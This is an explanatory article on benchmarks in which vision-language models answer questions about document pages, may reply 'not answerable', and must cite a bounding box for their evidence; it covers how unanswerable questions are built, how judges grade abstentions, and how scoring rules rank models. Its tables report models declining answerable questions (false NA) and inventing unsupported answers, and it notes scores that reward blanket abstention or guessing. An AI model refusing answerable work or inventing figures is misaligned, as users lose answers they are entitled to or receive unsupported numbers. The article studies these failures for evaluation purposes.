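# Scoring multimodal models that may answer "NA" and must cite the evidence region

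## The task: answering from a page, saying NA, and citing the evidence

Visual question answering is the task of writing an answer to a question about an image. In the document version, the image is a page or a whole file of pages, including any tables, charts and photographs. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, are now used for this task. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule) grade only the answer. In a smaller group of benchmarks, the model may also reply NA ("not answerable") when the document lacks the answer, and must point to the part of the page that supports any answer it does give.

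Both requirements come from work in which someone is accountable for the result. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) name law, finance and medicine as fields where every conclusion must be traceable to a specific place in the source. An auditor who receives a number from a fifty-page file without its location has to search the file to check it. If the file never contained the number, that search can be long and fruitless.

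### One page, two questions

In an invented example, a page from a company's annual report has a table with columns for 2023 and 2024. The revenue row shows $4.1 million and $4.8 million, and below it is a row for operating costs. A chart at the bottom of the page shows the number of employees.

A question is answerable if the source, meaning the page, document or image the model has to answer from, contains the answer. On this page, "What was the company's revenue in 2024?" is answerable, but the same question about 2022 is unanswerable, even though the table is where one would look for the answer.

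The model receives an instruction, the question as text, and one or more pages as images. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) uses single pages. Ma and colleagues supply complete PDFs as a sequence of page screenshots, averaging 40.6 pages per document, and nearly half of their questions come with several PDFs.

The prompt must allow NA and specify its exact wording, or a grader could mistake it for an answer. If the document does not answer the question, *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to explain briefly why, cite any relevant regions it checked, and give the single word "Unanswerable" as the final answer. Variants such as "I cannot answer" are not allowed. Other benchmarks use "Not answerable", "None" or "I don't know"; here, NA stands for all of these. Declining to answer, in whatever words, is called abstention.

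A good output for the 2024 question has three parts: "$4.8 million", page 12, and the numbers [0.12, 0.38, 0.88, 0.41]. The numbers describe a bounding box, a rectangle that marks a region of the page. In the format that Feng and colleagues use, the first pair gives the top-left corner and the second pair the bottom-right corner, as fractions of the page's width and height. This box is a thin strip across the page, a little above the middle, where the revenue row is. The number printed on a page often differs from the page's position in the file, so Feng and colleagues ask for both and go by the position in the file.

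The page and box together form the citation. The evidence region is the part of the page that actually supports the answer, and its size varies between benchmarks. CiteVQA and DocAttriBench use layout elements such as a paragraph, a table or a picture, so in the example the region would be the whole table. A finer annotation might mark only the revenue row or a single cell.

### Five outcomes, each with its citation

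Leaving the citation aside for a moment, five things can happen on the example page.

| Question | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 (answerable) | "$4.8 million" | Right answer |
| Revenue in 2024 (answerable) | "$4.1 million" | Wrong answer |
| Revenue in 2024 (answerable) | NA | False NA |
| Revenue in 2022 (unanswerable) | NA | Justified NA |
| Revenue in 2022 (unanswerable) | "$3.4 million" | Invented answer |

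Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, sort replies into the same five classes. They separate invented answers from wrong ones so that answering without evidence is not counted as an ordinary mistake. A sharper image might help someone who read the 2023 column by accident, but it would not help anyone find the 2022 revenue, because the page doesn't give it.

Sorting replies into these classes takes some judgement. "$4.8 million" and "4,800 thousand dollars" are the same answer, but a character-by-character comparison would not match them. Many benchmarks therefore grade replies with a judge model, a language model that compares the reply with the reference answer. Some also use one to grade the citations.

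The model must also draw a box around its evidence. If it answers "$4.8 million" and boxes the revenue row, a reader can check the answer there. If it boxes the employee chart instead, the answer is still correct, and a benchmark that grades only answers would give it full marks, but a reader who follows the citation finds nothing about revenue. If the model wrongly answers "$4.1 million" and boxes the revenue row, it found the right place but took the number from the neighbouring column. If it boxes the chart, both the answer and the citation are wrong.

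How much a correct citation shows depends on the size of the evidence region. If the benchmark counts a whole table as one region, a model can cite the right region but take its answer from the wrong cell, and the citation score will not reflect the error. The reader knows which table to look at but still has to check the number.

On the 2022 question, an invented answer cannot have a correct citation because no region supports it, though a hurried reader might accept a box around the revenue row. It is less obvious what a correct citation for a justified NA would be. Feng and colleagues instruct the model to cite the regions it checked, which is a sensible convention because a box around the table would show that the model had checked where the figure ought to be. However, they score regions only on answerable questions, so whatever a model cites in support of NA goes ungraded.

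Few benchmarks test all of these combinations. CiteVQA has no unanswerable questions because Ma and colleagues keep a question only if a strong model can answer it from the collected evidence. Every record in DocAttriBench also has an answer grounded in the page. In DocScope, by contrast, 78 of the 1,124 questions are unanswerable.

A cited region may support the answer even if the model did not use it to produce that answer. The model might have taken the number from a sentence elsewhere in the report and drawn the box around the table afterwards. A citation is faithful only if the answer depended on the cited region, and comparing boxes with an answer key does not test for that.

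### Three failures called hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean at least three different failures in this task, and any of them can occur without the others.

A model may describe something that the image does not contain, such as a 2022 column or a company logo that is not on the example page. Two of the standard measures that Madhusudhan and colleagues list, CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023), measure this failure in photographs. CHAIR counts the objects that a caption mentions but the photograph lacks, and POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

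A model may also read every cell of the table correctly and then answer a question that the source leaves open. The "$3.4 million" in the table of outcomes comes from extending the growth between 2023 and 2024 back one year. *InSight-doc* (2026), which presents a system for reading long documents, uses "hallucinate" in this sense when it describes unanswerable questions as testing whether a model recognises insufficient evidence or hallucinates an unsupported answer. The reply counts as invented even if the company really earned $3.4 million in 2022 and the model met its older accounts in training, because a reader with only this page cannot confirm it.

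In the third usage, Ma and colleagues call it attribution hallucination when a model gives the correct answer but cites a region that does not support it, as with "$4.8 million" and the employee chart. A test that checks only answers misses this failure because the answer is correct.

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these failures it counts. A model that never invents a figure for 2022 may still cite the wrong table. Research on object hallucination in photographs provides little information about either failure.

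### What NA claims

NA means that the page does not contain the requested information, such as the revenue for 2022. A model can be unsure even when the answer is on the page. For example, the revenue row may be in such small type that the model cannot read the figure for 2024. Declining to answer may be prudent, but NA would be false because a person could read the number on the same page.

Image resolution makes this boundary less clear. Ma and colleagues adjust the resolution of the page images to the amount of input each model can take. If shrinking a page makes its small print illegible, NA may be correct for the image the model received but wrong by the answer key, which is based on the original page. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the print was illegible or the model missed legible text.

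A model can also reach a justified NA by two routes. It may check the table and find no column for 2022, or its confidence may fall below a threshold. In one set-up, Madhusudhan and colleagues test the second route by having the model rate its own confidence from 1 to 5 and using a cut-off on that rating to decide whether the reply counts as an abstention. Both routes earn the same mark, although only the first gives the user information about the document.

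Benchmarks define unanswerable questions differently. Madhusudhan and colleagues call a question answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable otherwise, so a page with two conflicting revenue tables would call for NA even though it contains revenue figures. UNK-VQA, a set of altered photographs and questions, recognises four reasons for unanswerability. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 5,000 unanswerable examples from that set, the image lacked important information in 22.6%, while the question was hard to understand in 34.9%, called for outside knowledge in 23.4%, and had several plausible answers in 19.2%. Fewer than a quarter of the sampled examples are like the 2022 question, so a good score on such a set is weak evidence that a model notices a missing column.

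Whether a question is answerable also depends on the source supplied with it. The company's 2022 revenue is presumably in an earlier report, and perhaps on another page of the same one. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 text questions that lacked an answer in the Wikipedia article supplied with them. For some, the answer was available elsewhere on the web, and the benchmark had paired the question with the wrong article. In a long document, even the people who write the answer key can miss the relevant page. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a widely used benchmark, found one question that appeared twice for the same document, once with the answer "46%" and once with "Not answerable". The document gives the figure on page 97. Under the second key, a model that found the figure would have been penalized for inventing an answer.

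### Where the task came from

The option to abstain first appeared in text benchmarks. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote each question to be relevant to a paragraph that contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The 2022 question is built the same way, with revenue for two other years as the plausible wrong answers. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 21% came from swapping a name, number or date. When people or programs gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, roughly half of those answers exactly matched the plausible one. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended the problem to images, with unanswerable questions that arose naturally. Its 31,173 questions came from blind people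 who had photographed something with a phone and asked about it aloud, with no way to check that the picture showed what they needed. Crowdworkers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable, using two replies that a single NA would merge: "unsuitable image" for a picture too poor to read and "unanswerable" for one that did not contain the answer.

*Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (DUDE, 2023) has 41,541 document questions, of which 12.74% have the answer "None", such as a question about an empty table cell. The four earlier document datasets in its comparison had no such questions. Annotators also drew evidence boxes, but only for answers copied word for word from the page. MMLongBench-Doc (2024) uses longer files, with 1,082 questions on 135 PDFs that average 47.5 pages, according to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026). In the corrected edition, 208 of 1,071 questions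 are unanswerable. It has no evidence boxes, as De Grandis and colleagues point out. Region citation developed separately. VISA (2025) required models to box their evidence on single pages or stitched images, and in May 2026 CiteVQA and DocScope extended this to complete PDFs. Some of these newer datasets use models to identify the evidence, while others use people. Ma and colleagues hide one element at a time and count it as crucial if a strong model then fails to answer. In DocAttriBench (September 2026), De Grandis and colleagues choose the element whose removal most lowers a model's confidence in the reference answer. Feng and colleagues had 13 people mark the regions by hand. *VELD-QA* (October 2026) also relies on people, but at a much larger scale, with 15,000 human-written questions on 5,859 PDFs. Its supporting pages and elements are marked so that finding the evidence and interpreting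 it can be tested separately.

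## How unanswerable questions are made and abstentions recognised

People usually write questions about a document because it contains the answers, so benchmark builders have to create most unanswerable questions deliberately. A poor method produces questions that are too easy or that can actually be answered. Builders also need a rule for deciding whether a reply counts as NA, and two reasonable rules can grade the same reply differently.

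### Taking the answer out of reach

The least artificial method is to take an unedited photograph and ask about something it does not show. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators write such questions for part of *TUBench*, a benchmark with 1,203 answerable and 1,151 unanswerable questions. One photograph shows five people at a ribbon-cutting. Two wear black shoes and the other three pairs are out of sight, so nobody can tell whether all five people are wearing black shoes. Other questions concern a building that runs past the edge of the frame, or books whose titles are too small to read. Four leading models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) correctly classified only 50% to 59% of the questions about hidden objects, not much better than guessing, but 80% to 87% of those about facts of which the picture gives no sign, such as whether the ceremony was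 for a new school.

Another method keeps the question and replaces the image. For the question about 2024 revenue, the model would receive a page from the staff handbook instead of the page with the table. VISA has a similar no-answer condition. Replacing the image makes the task easier, as He and colleagues found when they tested 50 of their unanswerable photograph questions. The four models recognised 60% to 84% of them with the original pictures, 88% to 94% with similar pictures chosen by hand, and 96% to 98% with random pictures. A random picture has the wrong subject, so a model can reject it without searching for the missing detail. For a document, last year's report from the same company would presumably be a harder substitute than the handbook.

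A third option is to delete the evidence and leave everything else in place. In one of the TUBench tables, the question is whether the left or the centre midfielder took more shots. The left midfielder has 16 misses and 13 goals, for a total of 29 shots. The centre midfielder has 19 goals, but the annotators blanked the cell with his misses, so his total could be higher or lower. Information can also be deleted from the question. For geometry problems, He and colleagues removed one condition from the text and checked that the diagram did not supply it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) similarly withholds the outcome in simulated videos, either by hiding it behind a wall or by stopping the film too early.

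In multiple-choice tests, builders can make a question unanswerable by removing the right option. If the page gives a figure for 2024 revenue but the choices are $3.6 million, $4.1 million and $5.2 million, none of which match it, the correct reply is "None of the above". MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, includes questions of this kind. A good score on them shows that a model compares the options with the page instead of picking the nearest one, but the model might still miss that a column is absent from the page itself.

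### Swapping a detail in the question: VRD-UQA

The question about 2022 revenue on the example page came from changing a single year. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, automated this kind of change to build the VRD-UQA benchmark. They started with answerable questions from DUDE and MP-DocVQA, two collections of multi-page documents. A program finds the entities in each question (names, numbers, dates, places and words for parts of a document, such as "figure") and replaces one, two or three of them with entities of the same type from elsewhere in the same document. A language model then corrects the grammar.

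One original question was "Which are the holidays in 2009 when most people were killed while driving?" Two swaps and a rewrite turned it into "Which timeframe in 2011 had the most people killed while driving?" Both "timeframe" and "2011" occur in the document, so a search for the question's words would find them.

A swapped question may still be answerable, because the document may well cover 2011 too. Napolitano and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the models under test, check each page for an answer to every new question. They generated 2,176 candidates from 595 original questions and kept 593. When human reviewers examined questions that Gemini had marked unanswerable, they agreed with about 97% of its judgements. Most of the rejected candidates had few swaps, which makes sense, since a question with one changed year stays close to something the document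 may answer. Because Gemini checked one page at a time, it could have missed answers that depend on reading two pages together.

The researchers then tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini and several sizes of the open models Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Each model received the document in windows of one to three pages, and the correct reply for every window was "No answer". Page-level accuracy is the average share of correct replies. Document-level accuracy counts a question as correct only if every reply to it was correct.

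| Model | DUDE, document level | DUDE, page level | MP-DocVQA, document level | MP-DocVQA, page level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 59.9% | 75.4% | 58.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.0% | 83.5% | 49.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.3% | 78.6% | 39.4% | 83.8% |
| o3 | 23.9% | 66.3% | 16.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.4% | 63.8% | 26.4% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 7.0% | 24.8% | 3.7% | 21.1% |

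The smaller Qwen model scores higher than the larger one on single pages but lower on whole documents. It makes fewer mistakes, but they affect more questions. On these figures, the smaller model would suit someone who sends one page at a time, and the larger someone who asks about a whole file.

Models had the most trouble when structural words were swapped, for example when "Figure" became "Table". They handled changes to place names and numbers better. New entities taken from the page on display were the hardest to reject, while those from headers and footnotes did little harm. Accuracy fell as documents grew longer or contained a larger share of visual elements, and also when the window widened from one page to three.

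Some of the structural errors are arguably reasonable. If a user asks for the revenue "in the figure" and the number is in the table beside it, a helpful colleague would point to the table. VRD-UQA requires "No answer", so a model that corrects the user's mistake fails, as does one that invents a number. VRD-UQA also grades only unanswerable questions, so a program that always printed "No answer" would get full marks. The table above doesn't show how often these models refuse questions they could have answered.

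### When the label shows without the evidence

Editing a page can leave traces. If every unanswerable item in a benchmark has a blank cell and no answerable item does, a program could sort the items by looking for white rectangles, without reading the questions. A shortcut is any cue like this that predicts the label but has nothing to do with whether the evidence answers the question.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested several benchmarks for shortcuts. They ran each item through Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights fixed and recorded its hidden state, the network's internal list of numbers, just before it wrote its first word. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the item was answerable. The model received the question and any answer options without the image in one test, and the image without the question or instructions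 in the other. They trained the probe on four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotated the parts, and repeated the procedure three times. In a sound benchmark, neither the question nor the image alone should reveal whether an item is answerable, so the probe should perform close to chance.

| Items | How the unanswerable ones arise | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
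| TUBench, tables | Blanked cells | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| TUBench, geometry | Condition cut from the question | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, photographs | Natural gaps | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| MM-UPD, missing option | Right option removed | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | Image replaced | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| VAD-R | Natural gaps, after filtering | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row except the one for missing options, where always choosing "answerable" gives 57.4%. The pattern follows from how each dataset was built. In the TUBench tables, the answerable and unanswerable versions share the same question, so the clue to which is which comes from the edited image, which gives the answer away almost completely. In the geometry set, the two versions share a diagram, so the clue is in the wording. Questions about unedited photographs can also contain clues, because annotators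 who have to ask about something invisible tend to ask different questions, perhaps about purposes and contents instead of positions and colours, and the probe can detect the difference.

To check whether models treat any blank cell as a sign of NA, He and colleagues had run a control on 168 answerable table questions, covering a cell that had no bearing on the answer. Models that relied on this shortcut would have started to refuse these questions. Instead, the models tested did about as well as on the intact tables, and much worse on the tables where the crucial cell was missing. The shortcut was available, but these 2024 models did not use it when tested without training on the tables.

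The probe shows that anything that learns from labelled examples can pick up the cue, but the control shows that certain untrained models did not use it. A high score from a model trained on such tables would therefore be suspect. Mixing harmlessly covered tables into the benchmark would weaken the cue.

He and Chen instead used unedited photographs for their benchmark, VAD-R, and removed questions whose label a question-only probe could predict, which reduced 30,386 candidates to 8,357. This filter partly explains the low scores in the last row, because the filter and the final test use the same Qwen model. A different model might still find cues in the wording.

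### Questions that have an answer after all

Wrongly labelling a question unanswerable is worse than including an easy one, because it penalizes a model for finding the answer, as with the MMLongBench-Doc question whose answer was on page 97. Automatic generation seems to produce many such errors. Only 27% of the VRD-UQA candidates passed the check for unanswerability. For VAD-R, He and Chen had a second model review 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against their photographs and kept the 926 (23%) that it rated clearly unanswerable. Some of the rejected questions were probably unanswerable too, but a benchmark that skipped this step would be hard to trust. Some errors remained after the review. A human expert audited 100 VAD-R test questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and found 93 correct, six wrong and one borderline.

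Answers that a reader can infer are harder to catch than answers in plain sight. An example table from He and colleagues lists the quantity of a product demanded and supplied at five prices, and the question asks whether there is a shortage or a surplus at $155, the lowest price. Buyers want 22,600 units at that price. The annotators blanked the quantity supplied, so the official answer is "Unanswerable". But the other four supply figures, from the lowest price to the highest, are 9,400, 13,000, 16,600 and 20,200. They rise in steps of 3,600, so the missing value should be 5,800, which matches the original table. Even without that number, a reader can infer a shortage, because supply falls as the price falls and so should be below 9,400 at $155, far short of 22,600.

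One could defend the label on the grounds that a pattern in four cells does not prove what is in the fifth, just as extending a company's growth rate back to 2022 does not establish its revenue that year. But the two cases require different amounts of inference, and annotators need a rule for how much to allow before a question counts as unanswerable. In the review that He and colleagues describe, three reviewers checked TUBench's code and photograph questions but not its tables.

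Uncertain evidence can also support a definite answer. One TUBench item shows a program that prints "Hello" or "World" depending on a random number. Whether it will print "Hello" is unanswerable, but whether it prints "Hello" with a probability of 90% can be answered yes. For photographs, the annotators go by what an average person could tell from the image alone. They disregard, for example, that someone who attended a pictured ribbon-cutting would know what it was for.

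### Deciding whether a reply is NA

VRD-UQA uses the strictest rule, counting a reply as an abstention only if it uses a prescribed phrase. Multiple-choice tests make abstentions equally clear by listing NA as an option. When models reply freely, a grader can search for phrases from a list, such as "cannot determine" or "does not show", or ask a judge model whether the reply abstains. These rules give different results even on ordinary replies, such as the invented ones below to the question about 2022 revenue.

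| Reply | Exact match to "Not answerable" | Phrase list | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not answerable" | NA | NA | NA |
| "The table starts in 2023." | Answer | Answer, unless the list includes this wording | Probably NA |
| "The page does not show 2022, but it was probably $3.4 million." | Answer | NA | Depends on the instructions |
| "None" | Answer | Depends on the list | Unclear |
| Nothing at all | Answer | Answer | Depends on the instructions |

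The hedged reply in the third row matters most in practice because it warns the user but then gives a number that the page does not support, which the user may well copy. Under phrase-list matching, the warning makes the reply count as an abstention. A judge model can grade it either way, so the benchmark should specify whether the warning or the number determines the score.

"None" is ambiguous because it can be a correct answer. If someone asks how many directors resigned, "None" means zero. "n/a" is ambiguous too when it appears in a table cell, since a model that copies it has read the page correctly. A benchmark that uses "None" to mean NA can avoid the confusion only by excluding questions whose correct answer is "None".

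A similar problem affects multiple-choice tests that offer two ways to avoid a substantive answer. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a text-only medical test with 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. The options include both "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev, a model that can only choose among given options, picked a medical answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. The official key accepts only "I don't know", so Jev scores 10%. Accepting "None of the above" as well would raise the score to 48%. Rejecting every option is a sensible response to a question about a fictional organ, so the 10% score understates how often Jev detected a problem with the question.

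Graders also need a rule for empty and malformed replies. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho decided in advance to count invalid replies and refusals as wrong, although none occurred in 8,469 requests. Other researchers drop replies that they cannot parse. Suppose a model is given 100 unanswerable questions and returns NA for 60, a made-up answer for 30 and nothing for the other 10. Its rate of justified NA is 60% if empty replies count as wrong, 67% if they are dropped, and 70% if they count as abstentions. Crashes and length limits also produce empty replies, so counting them as abstentions can reward a model for failing to finish.

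### How well judges agree

Judge models do most of the grading of free-form replies. Pramono and colleagues use three, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Claude Opus 4.6, and take a majority vote. Across their grading tasks and datasets, all three judges agreed on 88.3% to 99.5% of replies. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was at least 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance.

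Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, since they may make the same mistakes. The researchers also compared judge labels with human ones and found 93.1% accuracy, close to the 93.8% agreement between two humans. But that comparison covered the type of error in replies that had already failed to abstain, so it does not directly test whether people and judges agree on what counts as an abstention.

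The most careful evidence comparing judge models with human annotators is text-only and concerns wrong answers more than NA. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 replies to general-knowledge questions from three small language models. A human annotator labelled each reply as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the agreement between the two was a kappa of 0.81. Seven judge models then labelled the same replies under differently worded instructions.

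One set of instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer does not support. Another explicitly distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradict it. With the first wording, kappa between GPT-5.4 and the human annotator was 0.31, 0.24 and 0.02 for the three sets of replies. With the second, it was 0.78, 0.77 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. Under the first wording, GPT-5.4 marked many correct replies as hallucinated because they added a true detail, and in the worst set it produced 144 false positives in 300 replies.

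Valjakka and colleagues rewrote the first definition in the more elaborate format of the second and saw no detectable gain, while a terse version of the second worked about as well as the full one, so longer instructions do not explain the improvement. The better definition did not help every judge. Llama-3-8B agreed less with the human on two of the three sets because it began to miss real errors.

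Simpler methods did worse than the strong judges with the better wording. Word overlap with the reference answer gave kappas of 0.35 to 0.47. A model that tests whether the reference logically implies the reply gave kappas below 0.06 at its standard setting, because it flagged nearly everything.

The strict definition suits document benchmarks better, since a reply should stay within the source. But a judge often receives only the short reference answer, not the page. If the reference is "$4.8 million" and the model writes "$4.8 million, up from $4.1 million", the added clause is on the page but not in the reference, so a strict judge may mark it as a hallucination. Giving the judge the evidence or telling it how to treat additions fixes this.

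The study's human annotators do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, because the reply asserts nothing false. They treat vague replies the same way, as unhelpful but not invented. That works for labelling hallucinations, but it does not settle whether the reply deserves credit as NA. One version of the judge instructions adds a rule that any confident, specific reply is a hallucination when the reference is something like "Unknown" or "Cannot be determined". Unanswerable questions need this rule. Across the whole sample, where such references are a special case, the rule made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini, the main judge in the comparison.

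### Telling the model that NA is possible

Prompt wording can change results more than the choice of model. In the table below, the lower figure in each NA column comes from a prompt that does not mention that evidence may be missing. False NA is the share of answerable questions that the model declined to answer.

| Test | Model | NA on unanswerable questions | False NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Chen, photographs | Average of eight open models | 11.4% → 78.0% | 0.0% → 22.8% |
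| He and Chen, photographs | Average of three closed models | 16.3% → 94.9% | 2.0% → 31.6% |
| Pramono and colleagues, video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Pramono and colleagues, video | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| Pramono and colleagues, video | Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Pramono and colleagues, video | Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

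Pramono and colleagues kept the question and added an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, whereas He and Chen asked the model only for a yes or no to "can a viewer reliably answer the question?" This tests the judgement of answerability on its own, but nobody using a document assistant would ask that, and the large rise in false NA may not carry over to a prompt that merely permits NA.

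The video results are closer to ordinary use, and they are encouraging for the larger models. One added instruction raised GPT-5 from 10% to 57% while adding less than one false NA per hundred answerable questions. The same instruction made Gemma 4 E4B decline about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. If a benchmark reported only the first column, both changes would look like improvements.

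Output format alone can change how often a model abstains. When Pramono and colleagues asked for a reply in fixed fields, without mentioning NA, the abstention rate of LLaVA-Video-7B on unanswerable questions fell from 35% to 15%, while that of the large Qwen3-VL Instruct rose from 38% to 44%. Benchmarks that require a bounding box have to prescribe some format, so their scores may partly reflect how models react to that format.

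For documents, Napolitano and colleagues report that telling models that some questions may be unanswerable significantly improved results in VRD-UQA, and that adding a transcript of the page helped further. Some of the gain may come from models using the expected abstention phrase, since exact-match scoring misses abstentions worded differently.

Warning a model that some questions may have no answer increases abstention much more than just listing NA as an option. In the text-only medical test, every question offered "I don't know or cannot answer", yet GPT-6 Sol (2026) chose it for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where it was correct. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier study of the same test in which the rate for GPT-4o, a much older model, rose from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8% once the prompt included such a warning.

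## How right answers, wrong answers and NA are turned into a score

After a grader sorts a model's replies into the five outcomes, the benchmark needs a rule for scoring each one. Suppose three models take a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. Model A never answers NA. Model B answers NA to 31 questions, and about half of those NAs are justified. Model C is a one-line program that prints NA for every question.

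| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 64 | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| False NA | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| Justified NA | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Invented answer | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Several common scoring rules assign points to each outcome and add them up. Model A scores higher under the first rule below, and Model B scores higher under the other three.

| Rule | Right | Wrong or invented | False NA | Justified NA | A | B | C |
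|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 56 | 0 |
| Accuracy with NA credited | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 71 | 20 |
| One point off per error | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 43 | 0 |
| Four points off per error | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 4 | 0 |

### Accuracy, with and without credit for NA

Counting only correct answers treats every NA as a failure. B gets no credit for its 15 justified NAs, and the 20 unanswerable questions have no effect on the score. Crediting justified NAs puts B ahead, 71 to 64, but it also gives C 20 points for answering NA to all 100 questions.

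C, which always answers NA, can outscore real models. Ma, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, credit NA in their accuracy score, and 223 of their 1,082 questions are unanswerable, so C would get 20.6%. Of the 14 vision-language models they tested, 11 scored lower, including Claude 3 Opus with 17.4%. Ten of the 11 were open models that received dozens of pages pasted together into at most five images. Later models do much better, and the 19 on OpenIXCLab's *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* have accuracy scores from 25.1 to 61.9. C's score still helps readers interpret these results, since the lowest is only 4.5 points above it. Madhusudhan and colleagues make this comparison easy by including programs that always or never abstain among their baselines.

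A single total also doesn't show where the points came from. Madhusudhan and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of question. A gets 80% on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones, B gets 70% and 75%, and C gets 0% and 100%. These pairs describe the models well but don't rank them. A plain average of the two gives A 40%, B 72.5% and C 50%, so C, a program that reads nothing, scores higher than A despite A's 80% on answerable questions.

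*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making models abstain more often, instead uses the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so A and C both get 0% and B gets 72.4%. This removes the reward for C's strategy, but it also gives A the same score as C, even though many people would find A useful and nobody would find C useful.

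### Precision and recall of NA

Another approach is to score the abstentions. Precision is the share of a model's NAs that are justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it gives NA. B has a precision of 15 out of 31 (48%) and a recall of 15 out of 20 (75%). Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 59%. C has 100% recall but only 20% precision, so its F1 is 33%. A gives no NAs, so its precision is undefined and its F1 is 0% by convention.

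None of these figures depends on whether the answers are right. If all 56 of B's right answers became wrong, its abstention F1 would still be 59%. The measure is useful for studying abstention, but someone choosing a model also needs its accuracy on answerable questions.

Madhusudhan and colleagues combine both in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. They group invented answers with wrong ones, as cases where the model should have answered NA, and contrast them with right answers. By the usual formula, B scores about 0.30. For A and C the formula divides by zero, and the convention is again to record 0. If an answerable question is beyond a model's ability, this measure penalizes both a wrong answer, which counts as a failure to answer NA, and NA, which counts as a false NA.

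### The F1 of MMLongBench-Doc

Ma, Zang and colleagues also report a "generalized F1", which is 44.9% for GPT-4o, but their paper gives no formula for it. It cannot be the abstention F1, because GPT-4o correctly gave NA on 20.2% of the unanswerable questions, so its abstention F1 could not exceed 34% even with perfect precision.

A definition that fits the published figures applies precision and recall to answers instead. Recall is the number of right answers divided by the number of answerable questions, and precision is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions the model attempted. In the example, A has a recall of 64 out of 80 and a precision of 64 out of 100, for an F1 of 71%. B attempts 69 questions, so its recall is 56 out of 80 and its precision is 56 out of 69, for an F1 of 75%. C scores 0. Under this definition, a justified NA earns no points, but it avoids a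 failed attempt that would lower precision.

The choice between accuracy and F1 changed the ranking in the paper's results. In one test, the researchers gave language models text that a program had extracted from each document instead of page images.

| Model, working from extracted text | Single-page questions | Cross-page questions | Unanswerable questions | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
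| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 16.4% | 73.4% | 31.2% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 29.3% | 18.6% | 30.1% | 30.5% |

Gemini leads on accuracy because it gave NA so often. If the reconstructed formula is right, these figures imply that it attempted about 470 of the 1,082 questions and GPT-4o about 990. Gemini's lead is also only 1.1 points, and when the researchers checked 100 replies from each model's image-reading version by hand, they disagreed with the automatic grading on four of Gemini's and six of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's 5.7-point lead in F1 is more substantial, but it reflects a preference for answers over abstentions as well as better reading.

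Under the reconstructed formula, this F1 also rewards some guessing, because one more attempt raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, while a model at 80% needs more than a 40% chance. The score therefore encourages more guessing from weaker models, which is the opposite of what most users would want.

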